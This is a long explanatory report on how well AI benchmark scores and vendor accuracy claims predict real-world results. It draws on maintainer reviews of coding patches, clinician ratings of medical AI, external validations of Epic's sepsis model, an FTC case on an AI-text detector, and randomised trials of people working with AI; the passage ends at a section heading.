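Even a high correlation across models doesn't prove that raising one score will raise the other. Across the three original Qwen models and the seven tuned ones, the rank correlation between SWE-bench Verified and writing a missing method is about 0.77. But the four tuned models with 32 billion parameters that came from Qwen2.5-Coder gained an average of 30 points on SWE-bench Verified and only 3 points at writing methods, and they lost an average of 13 points at repairing them. To show that a gain carries over, researchers have to compare a system before and after a change, on both the benchmark and the outcome. A result for one way of raising the score may not hold for another.

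## Checks by people who would rely on the output

Some researchers have shown AI output to people who would have to use it, such as software maintainers and doctors, and asked whether it was good enough. Others have compared the accuracy of installed systems with what their makers stated.

### Patches that pass the tests

The engineering manager assumed that a patch which passes the tests resolves the issue. METR published a direct check of this assumption in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and models score about as well on those 95 as on the full set.

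The AI patches came from Epoch AI's runs of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. METR submitted them as pull requests to private copies of the projects, and the maintainers either accepted each one or requested changes. The maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches, including 265 that had passed the automated grader and 31 that had failed. They knew that people had written some of the patches they reviewed, but not which ones.

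The human patches were there to show how strict the maintainers were. All 47 were original fixes that the projects had in fact merged, yet the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers differ over style, so even a good patch may be turned down. METR allowed for this by dividing:

scaled acceptance = share of AI patches accepted / 0.68.

If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, its scaled acceptance was 50%.

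The maintainers' acceptance rate, after scaling, was on average 24.2 percentage points below the automated grader's pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7. The published averages imply that about 58% of attempts passed the grader and the maintainers accepted 23%, or 33% after scaling. The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points in scikit-learn, 23 in Sphinx and 43 in pytest.

That standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%. With 47 human patches, the true figure could plausibly be from about 55% to 81%. The gap would then be about 16 points at one end of that range and 30 at the other, so the level claim fails at both ends.

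Other choices could have widened or narrowed the gap. The human patches were already part of the projects, so maintainers might have recognised some and accepted them more readily, which would make the AI patches look worse. But METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the AI patches. It also counted every patch that failed the grader as rejected, although OpenAI's audit found that some of the benchmark's tests fail valid fixes. The maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches covering 27 issues and found a valid fix for only one issue. Correcting for this hardly changed the result, but the 31 patches were not a random sample.

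### Whether acceptance rose more slowly

The automated pass rate also rose faster than scaled acceptance, by 9.6 points a year, but this finding is much weaker. Its standard error is 5.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about -1 to about 20 points a year.

The average gap uses all five models, but a trend depends heavily on the earliest and latest, so adding or dropping one model can change it a lot. When METR left out GPT-5, which was not the best model on the benchmark at its release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the pass rate, though that result is noisy too. The study is therefore strong evidence against reading a SWE-bench Verified score as the share of issues resolved, but it provides little evidence on whether gains on the benchmark carry over.

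### Why maintainers turned patches down

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. The patch did not fix the issue, it broke other code, or its code was of poor quality, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* stresses that many rejections were for basic functional faults that the tests had missed.

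The reasons changed from one model to the next. Claude Opus 4 passed the grader on 60 tasks, against 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches, because many of the new passes were poorly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then passed only 63, but its code was better. Someone following the benchmark would have overrated the upgrade to Opus 4 and underrated the one to Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 passed 61 tasks, about the same as Opus 4, but METR found that its code was substantially worse than the Anthropic models' code. With about 95 tasks per model, differences of this size are only suggestive.

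METR also converted the results into time horizons for a 50% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes based on the automated grader's results and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. Both numbers are rough because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

The manager can estimate from the averages that about 58% of passing patches would be acceptable after scaling. If that share held for the company's issues, a system that passes the tests on 60% of them would finish about 35%. Using the system on a one-hour issue would then save time on average only if briefing it and checking its patch took less than 21 minutes, compared with 36 minutes if every passing patch were acceptable.

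That calculation assumes developers throw away every patch they wouldn't merge, but they might repair a badly named variable in a minute. Each model had one attempt at a task and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally use. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems and doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches.

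The study covers one benchmark and one scaffold, and the newest model it tested is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which developers have since surpassed several times. According to The Decoder, Joel Becker, one of the researchers, pointed out that even a tenfold gap closes quickly if AI capabilities double every three to six months. At that pace, a model would need roughly 8 to 16 months to go from an 8-minute horizon to a 50-minute one. But its score from the automated grader would presumably have risen too, so a reader who took the new score literally could still overestimate the model.

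### General and specialised medical AI

People agree on what a merge decision means, but doctors who judge an answer to a medical question have to weigh several qualities at once. Two comparisons published in 2026 reached opposite conclusions about the same product.

The first appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June. Eric Oermann and colleagues tested two AI tools sold to clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, against three general models. Dennstädt gives the scores in *Medicine*, an article for the news site heise.

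| System | Exam questions (MedQA) | Open-ended cases (HealthBench, out of 100) | Doctors' ratings of real queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The first two columns are each based on 500 questions. The third is based on 100 anonymised queries that doctors had typed into a GPT-based chatbot at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York. Twelve doctors, three per answer, rated the answers for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity without knowing which system had written them.

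The general models score above the specialised tools in all three columns. The exam scores put the five systems in the same order as the doctors' ratings, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. The HealthBench order differs in one place: GPT-5.2 scores well ahead of Gemini, whereas the doctors rated Gemini slightly higher.

The gaps between systems carried over less well. On the exam, Claude beat OpenEvidence by 0.6 points, or three questions out of 500, and trailed GPT-5.2 by four points. A buyer would have grouped Claude with the specialised tools from these scores, but the doctors rated it almost level with GPT-5.2 and clearly above OpenEvidence. According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, the general models also did better on most individual queries, so a few very bad answers don't explain the gap in the averages.

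For some purposes, the ranking matters less than it appears to. The doctors' safety ratings showed no statistically significant difference between the systems. Dennstädt notes that UpToDate's tool declined to answer 19% of the real queries, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models. A doctor who wants every question answered would dislike this, but a cautious hospital might not. Google's ordinary AI search summary, which costs nothing extra, scored 3.27, about the same as the two specialised products.

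The makers of both specialised tools criticised the study. Spichak reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product. Oermann replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed its interests as the rules required. UpToDate objected that outsiders couldn't reproduce the sample, and the researchers had indeed published only some of the 100 queries.

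The journal's reviewers had raised a more serious technical point, that the general models had probably trained on the benchmark questions and answers. The researchers responded by adding the 100 real queries. Contamination could have raised the general models' scores in the first two columns, but it is a poor explanation for the third, because those queries came from inside a hospital. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who took no part in the study, told Spichak that general models have an advantage in such ratings because they write more fluently.

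### The opposite result

Later the same month, OpenEvidence emailed 12,000 US physicians and invited them to judge answers from its own tool and three general models. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) analyses the replies of the 149 doctors who completed the evaluation. Each doctor saw questions from their own specialty with two unlabelled answers side by side, and said which was better on five criteria, including accuracy and usefulness. The main set had 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence.

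The measure was the win difference, the share of comparisons a system won minus the share it lost. For accuracy, the figures were:

| System | Win difference on accuracy |
|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 points |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 points |

OpenEvidence also came first on the other four criteria.

The two studies tested different versions of GPT and Claude, but both included Gemini 3.1 Pro. Doctors in one study rated Gemini's answers above OpenEvidence's, while those in the other preferred OpenEvidence's. OpenEvidence may have improved between the tests, but this is hard to confirm because it has no public version numbers.

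The two studies' rankings may also differ because of where their questions came from. Each study took its real queries from users of the kind of tool that came out ahead. Doctors may use a general chatbot for some questions and a reference tool for others. Adam Rodman, a physician interviewed by Spichak, looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes difficult cases to a general model. If each tool is best at the questions its users ask, both rankings could be right for their own samples.

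But this can't explain everything, because the two teams disagreed about which kind of system was better even on questions from the same benchmark, HealthBench. When Feng and colleagues had doctors compare answers to 187 of its questions, OpenEvidence won again, though by a smaller margin of 14.1 points on accuracy. In the *Nature Medicine* study, it had trailed every general model on HealthBench by at least 14 points.

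The *Nature Medicine* team used a panel of three AI models to grade benchmark answers, while Feng and colleagues asked specialist doctors which of two answers they preferred. The use of AI graders alone doesn't explain the disagreement between the studies. When Feng and colleagues gave AI models the same pairs of answers, the models generally agreed with the doctors about which system was best but not about the order of the rest, and GPT-5.5 notably favored its own answers. HealthBench's fixed marking criteria may reward different qualities from those doctors notice when comparing two answers.

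Answer length may also explain some of GPT-5.5's poor showing. It gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and every system won more often than it lost on accuracy when its answer was the longer one.

The second study has more doctors and a public dataset, but OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the participants, which is an obvious weakness. Feng and colleagues, who are not affiliated with the company, agreed the plan in advance and analysed the data without knowing which system was which. Only 1.2% of the doctors contacted finished the evaluation, and about half of those had OpenEvidence accounts. The tool's advantage was smaller but still present among doctors without accounts. Doctors judging the same pair of answers agreed only modestly once chance agreement was removed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored between 0.23 and 0.38 on four criteria and 0.09 on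 how easy an answer was to verify.

Neither study can settle which system a hospital should choose. The hospital could ask its own doctors to compare answers to their own questions. This is feasible because a comparison typically took about two minutes, but it would show only which answers the doctors prefer. Ghassemi told Spichak that there is too little evidence to say whether any of these systems improves patients' health.

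### Five tools at one hospital

Between January and November 2019, researchers observed how managers in the radiology department of a large US hospital assessed five AI tools. Each tool had performed well on standard accuracy measures, but none met the managers' expectations when the department tried it out (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021, *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*).

The managers traced much of the trouble to the "ground truth", the labels that developers treat as correct when they train and test a tool. One tool estimated a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand. Radiologists use different reference atlases for this, and the same radiologist may give different answers on different days. Another tool marked the edges of brain tumours, and there is no agreed method for doing this. High accuracy meant that these tools agreed with particular experts' labels, which were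 themselves uncertain.

Suppose an expert's labels are right 90% of the time and a tool agrees with 95% of them. The tool could be correct anywhere from 85% of the time, if all the disagreements are on labels that were right, to 95%, if they are all on labels that were wrong. A hospital can't work out from the published figure of 95% where in that range the tool lies.

Radiologists deal with such uncertainty by drawing on other information and on experience that the labels don't record. Lebovitz and colleagues studied one department and early image-recognition tools, so their account explains how a high score can mislead, but it is weaker evidence of how often this happens.

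### Epic's sepsis model

The best-known outside check of an installed medical model examined one that warned hospital staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, whose software holds patient records for a large share of US hospitals, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

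The Michigan researchers measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but they found 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model caught a third of sepsis cases. For every 1,000 hospital stays, it gave about 22 correct warnings and 159 false alarms, and missed about 44 cases.

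Epic's own analysis wasn't necessarily wrong. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the two sides defined the start of sepsis differently. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise and of little clinical use. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection, so a warning that arrives afterwards can count as a correct prediction without giving the doctor any new information.

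Newer evidence covers more of Epic's products. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pools 22 outside studies of Epic's models and compares the results with Epic's own figures.

| What the model predicts | AUC reported by Epic | Average AUC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
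| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death in the near future | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The outside average was lower in every row, but the gaps vary widely. Epic's number for deterioration was almost exactly right. The readmission gap is small and may come from the choice of patients, because the outside studies included one from Switzerland and two of unusual patient groups. The readmission model reached between 0.72 and 0.76 at three Duke University hospitals, in line with Epic's claim. The shortfalls for sepsis and for the end-of-life model are too large to attribute to the choice of patients.

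An average also hides differences between hospitals. Within one network of nine hospitals, the sepsis model's AUC ranged from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.72. A hospital that knew the true average still would not have known how well the model would work on its own wards. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run such a model silently at first, comparing its predictions with patients' outcomes before staff receive any alerts.

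### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using it, and more than 100 still used the first version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, with both versions running on the same patients.

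Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for the new version. The four systems measured 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92, so three of the four results fell within or above that range. The improvement carried over too. The old version's AUC at the same sites ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so the average gain was at least 0.08, compared with 0.05 between the midpoints of Epic's two published ranges.

A good AUC still left staff with many false alarms. When the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. At the site with the highest AUC, 0.92, 20% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 26% at the site where the AUC was 0.85. Alerts were more likely to be right at the second site because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

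The study also excluded patients who met the definition of sepsis within their first hour, before a blood count was available. They made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The exclusion is reasonable because Epic recommends ignoring the model's unstable early scores, but the AUC applies only to the remaining patients.

### A detector advertised as 98% accurate

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has also checked an advertised accuracy figure. Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool that judged whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. The FTC set out its allegations in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025).

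Students in Norway had built the model behind Workado's tool for an undergraduate thesis and published it with their test results. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and the 98.3% came from tests on academic text. Workado marketed the tool mainly for blog posts and advertising copy, and said it also recognised text from GPT-4, Claude and Bard. According to the FTC, the company never tested it on these kinds of text.

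The students' best accuracy on non-academic writing was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts. The FTC's announcement of the proposed settlement called 53% the tool's accuracy and said it did "no better than a coin toss". This is harsher than the complaint's figures support. If both numbers come from one test with equal amounts of human and AI writing, the model correctly cleared about 96% of the human texts, whereas a coin toss would clear half. The 98.3% figure was therefore wrong both for a student worried about a false accusation, who needed the accuracy on human texts, and for a teacher hoping to catch cheats, who needed the accuracy on AI texts.

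Workado settled, and the commission approved the final order after a public comment period. The company may not advertise the accuracy of its AI detectors without competent and reliable evidence. It must keep that evidence, notify eligible customers and file compliance reports. The original score was probably an honest result for research abstracts, but Workado allegedly deceived customers by using it to sell a tool for other kinds of writing.

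### Why these cases give no failure rate

Researchers and regulators mostly examine a claim when they have some reason to doubt it. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 products have seriously overstated accuracy claims, and investigators look into the 40 products that have attracted complaints. If they find that 30 of these claims were overstated, someone who reads only the published cases will see a failure rate of 75%, while the rate among all products is 5%.

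The review of Epic's models is less exposed to this problem, because Patel and colleagues searched for every published validation, favourable or not. But hospitals chose which models to test and which results to submit. Patel and colleagues suspect that poor results are less likely to be published, which would make Epic's models look better than they are. On the other hand, a surprising failure of a widely used product may be easier to publish than a routine confirmation, which would make the models look worse than they are.

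To estimate how often products match their stated accuracy, researchers would need to pick them at random from a complete list, such as a regulator's register of approved devices, and test each one where people use it, whether or not anyone had complained.

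## Randomised trials of people working with AI

A hospital could confirm that a tool is as accurate as its maker says and still not know whether its doctors do better with it. Similarly, a system that resolves 60% of a company's software issues might not save its developers any time. To find out, researchers compare people who have the AI with similar people who don't.

### What random assignment adds

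Comparing people who choose to use AI with people who don't can mislead. If the fastest developers in a team are also the first to adopt a new tool, they will finish sooner than their colleagues even if the tool is useless. In a randomised trial, researchers let chance decide who works with the AI. Skill, enthusiasm and the difficulty of the work then differ between the groups only by luck, which statistical formulas can allow for. The trial measures

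benefit of AI = average result with AI − average result without AI.

This formula doesn't include the model's own score. Suppose people working alone solve 80% of some problems and a model solves 70%. If their failures are independent and people always recognise a correct answer, together they will solve 94%. If people instead ignore a model that solves 95%, they will still solve only 80%.

Researchers can also test a claimed gain by randomly assigning people to use either the old model or the new one. The difference in results between the two groups is the benefit of the upgrade, so the trial doesn't need a group without AI.

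### Medical advice for the public

Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmark papers, ran a trial with Payne and other colleagues involving 1,298 adults in the UK (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill in everyday life, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios, chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the medical conditions behind their choice. The three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four other doctors had listed relevant conditions.

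The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home. Most of this last group, the control, used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups supplied 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios and asked them the same questions directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using AI, which means that at most about 48% of the control group named one.

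The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, which was not detectably different from the control group. Guessing would have been right 20% of the time.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as correct if any condition it listed was relevant, and people listed 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed more had more chances to be right. Comparing the users with the control group is fairer, because people wrote the lists in both groups.

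### Where the information was lost

The researchers also searched the conversations for the conditions each model mentioned, which shows how much went wrong before the model gave its advice and how much afterwards.

| Group | Model named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Model named one in conversation | Relevant conditions listed per response (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42 to 0.54 |
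| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39 to 0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34 to 0.43 |
| Control | – | – | 0.55 to 0.67 |

Participants often left out symptoms. In a random sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the participant added more later. This helps explain why the models named a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, compared with 95% when they had the full text.

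The larger loss came after the models had answered. A relevant condition appeared in about 69% of conversations but in at most 34.5% of participants' final answers. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

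In one pair of conversations, two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which can be signs of bleeding around the brain. The model advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Bean, Payne and colleagues treat this as an example of inconsistent advice. But only the second person had said that the headache came on suddenly, a detail a doctor would normally ask about, and its absence from the first conversation may partly explain the difference.

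### Whether test scores predicted the results

The researchers then checked whether a benchmark could have predicted these failures. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, which is drawn from medical licensing exams. They scored each of the three models on the questions for each of the ten scenarios, giving 30 model-scenario pairings.

The exam score was higher than people's accuracy on the course of action in 26 of the 30 pairings, and higher than their accuracy on conditions in all 30. The exam scores were largely uncorrelated with people's results. In several pairings, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the scenario right.

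This is strong evidence against the level claim, but the lack of correlation is less conclusive. Some scenarios had few matching questions, such as six for tinnitus and ten for bleeding around the brain. A score of 80% on six questions has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, which would hide a moderate correlation. Most of the variation also came from differences between illnesses, but a buyer wants to know about differences between models. The trial provides little evidence about those because it tested only three models. Command R+ had the lowest score on conditions when tested alone and the highest in conversation, yet its users listed the fewest relevant conditions.

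The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations with the three models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. When simulated patients did ten points better on one scenario than another at choosing a course of action, real people did only about two to three points better. At naming conditions, the simulated patients' results had no relationship to real people's. These estimates are also imprecise, because each pairing of model and scenario had only ten simulated conversations. But a developer who relied on the simulation instead of testing with people would have greatly overestimated how well people would do.

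Rebecca Payne, the trial's lead medical practitioner, concluded in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that AI "just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician". The trial supports a narrower conclusion, because it compared chatbots with search engines, not with physicians. Participants also worked from a written description, whereas real patients know their own symptoms but may be frightened.

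The data come from August to October 2024, and current models are much stronger. A newer model might address both losses by asking better questions and stating its main recommendation more clearly. Higher exam scores alone would not address them, since the tested models could already give the correct answer about 95% of the time. Bean, Payne and colleagues say it is unclear whether gains on medical benchmarks will lead to better results with real users.

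### Experienced developers in early 2025

METR ran the best-known trial of AI in software work, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Because each developer worked under both conditions, differences in skill between developers could not explain the result.

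On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported how long each task took, including the time spent on changes that reviewers asked for. Project maintainers reject many AI patches that pass the tests, so measuring only the time to the first working version would leave out the time needed to improve them.

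Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The 95% interval runs from 2% to 39% longer, so the trial is fairly good evidence of a slowdown but leaves its size uncertain.

Earlier experiments had found large speedups. In one that Becker and colleagues discuss, developers wrote a basic web server 56% faster with AI. That task was self-contained, had tests the developers could see, and resembled much public code, so it was much closer to a benchmark than to most professional work. The projects in METR's trial averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards. Their developers already knew them well, which left less for an assistant to contribute.

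Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed, unclear or no evidence for the rest. Lack of practice may have contributed, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls using some of the time saved to clean up the AI's code, which often broke simple conventions. The developer had not bothered to give the model written instructions, which would have prevented much of this.

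### What developers believed

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected before the trial that AI would cut the time to 76 minutes, and afterwards they believed it had cut it to 80. The measured time with AI was 119 minutes. Outside experts were even further off. Economists predicted 61 minutes and machine learning researchers predicted 62.

Counting lines of code would also have made AI seem to raise productivity, even though the work took longer with it. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, reports that among ten of these developers, tasks done with AI added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines of code as tasks done without it.

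More recent self-reports are much higher. According to Kwa, people in a METR survey said AI had made them around twice as productive. If they misjudged their speed as badly as the developers in 2025, who believed a task took 80 minutes when it took 119, the true figure would be about 1.3 times. But one small trial can't establish a standard correction, and people who have used AI daily for a year may judge its effect more accurately.

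Survey answers can also be too high because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. Kwa gives the example of a web page that shows how a project's tasks depend on one another. Building it might be 20 times faster with AI, but nobody would have built it by hand, so the benefit is small. METR therefore asked about speed and value separately in a 2026 survey, defining value by what respondents, their team or their managers would find valuable.

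### The later developer trial

In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools. It involved 57 developers, including ten from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
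| Later trial, 10 returning | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Later trial, 47 new | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither result on its own shows that AI saved time. The change among returning developers is harder to attribute to chance, because their result differs from the early one by about 2.3 standard errors if the two are treated as independent. But the tools, the developers' experience with AI, their pay and the mix of tasks had all changed, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from better models.

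The trial probably understates the benefit of AI. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without it, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would take equally long without AI, and AI saves 5% of the time on six of them and 50% on the other four. The average saving is 23%. If the developer withholds those four tasks from the trial, the measured saving will be 5%.

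Other problems could push the estimate in either direction. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running and found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. Others said the quality of their work differed with and without AI, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote, so the two sets of times aren't always for equivalent work. METR concluded that developers were likely to be faster with AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much faster. Finding people willing to work without AI has since become even harder, and Kwa reports that this prevented another trial of the same kind.

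### Novices on a computer and in a laboratory

Two trials of people with little biology experience show how much the benefit of AI can depend on the setting. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but the models alone often scored higher than novices using them.

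Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested 153 novices in a physical laboratory over eight weeks. All could use the internet, and a random half could also use leading language models from mid-2025, which the researchers had picked for their results on biology benchmarks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the main sequence of procedures, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

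So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The interval for the completion rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. A later analysis pooling all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though no effect was also plausible. The trial makes a very large benefit unlikely, but it doesn't show that the models were useless.

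In the laboratory, between the second and eighth weeks, participants who had AI came to believe that it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. A person's enthusiasm for a tool they haven't used for the job is therefore weak evidence that it will help.

The benefit may have been so much larger on the computer tasks because they were much more like the benchmarks on which the models already did well. In the laboratory, people also had to find the right materials, handle equipment and notice when something had gone wrong.

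### Trials that compare models

All these trials compared people who had AI with people who didn't. They didn't test whether a stronger model helps more than a weaker one, which a company needs to know when deciding whether to pay for an upgrade.

In the first of two papers called *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) randomly assigned 300 professional translators to work with one of 13 language models or without one, across 1,800 tasks. For every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, the translators worked 12.3% faster and their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations. The gains were four times as large for less skilled translators. This is direct evidence that better models can help people more, though translation is a task that language models do well and that leaves little else for the person to do.

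For the second experiment, Merali (2025) recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers for more varied tasks, such as revising a financial report or assessing a contract with a supplier. Each participant again received one of 13 models or none. Graders with experience in the same field marked the work out of seven, and a mark of at least five doubled a participant's pay.

Merali reports that each year of progress in models cut the time per task by 8%, or about two minutes on a 25-minute task. Part of this reduction may come from having any AI at all rather than a newer model. Merali assigned the control group, which had no AI, the earliest possible release date, November 2022. This group worked more slowly, so if the trend line includes them, it would slope downwards even if all 13 models were equally helpful. Merali also estimated that each tenfold increase in computing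 power saved 6% of the time, but chance could easily have produced that result.

On analysis and writing tasks, people without AI averaged 3.52 out of seven for quality, and people with AI averaged 4.34. The models' own answers improved by about half a mark for each tenfold increase in computing power, and the strongest scored around six. Yet people who used the strongest models did no better than people who used the weakest.

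| | Model alone | Person with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest models | 3.3 to 3.7 | about 4.3 |
| Strongest models | 5.0 to 6.0 | about 4.3 |

Participants improved the weak models' drafts but made the strong models' answers worse. Merali suggests that people stop once the work seems good enough. The bonus gave them a reason to aim higher, but they may not have been able to tell work that would score a six from work that would score a four. Some may also have barely used the model, since participants rated their own use at an average of only 3.59 out of five. Anyone who ignored the model would get the same mark whichever one they had.

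A gain in the model's own score did not detectably improve the quality of the work people did with it. The models had no tools and worked only through a text chat, and the tasks were short. A company that sends a strong model's answer straight to a client would get the full improvement, as well as any mistakes a person would have caught.

### Two comparisons with newer models

In the pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of working time to shorten the running time of the same script, which fine-tunes a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

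This is the most direct recent evidence that upgrading to a stronger model can help, but it doesn't show how much better the final scripts were. If people with Opus 4.6 had cut the running time by 48% after 4.4 hours and by 50% after eight, people with Fable 5 would count as 1.8 times as fast if they reached 50% at 4.4 hours, a lead of only two percentage points. A script's running time is also easy to measure after every change, whereas most work gives an AI system much less feedback.

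An accidental experiment provides contrary evidence. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated trade article, summarises a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5, and its users mostly went back to Opus 4.8 for about two and a half weeks. The amount of work they merged into their projects barely changed. Hua also found no reliable increase in merged work after five other model upgrades in 2026.

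The order affected keen and reluctant users alike, which removes much of the usual problem of people choosing their own model. But developers weren't randomly assigned, so other events in June could have influenced the result. Some of the code merged during those weeks may have been written earlier with Fable 5. A count of merged work also leaves out its quality and difficulty, and the count can't rise much if colleagues are already reviewing as much code as they can.

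Both results could be right. Fable 5 may help people solve a hard, self-contained problem sooner without increasing how much a team merges in a month. The trials also compared Fable 5 with different older models. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6, so the gap between it and Fable 5 may be smaller.

### Why so few trials test the gain claim

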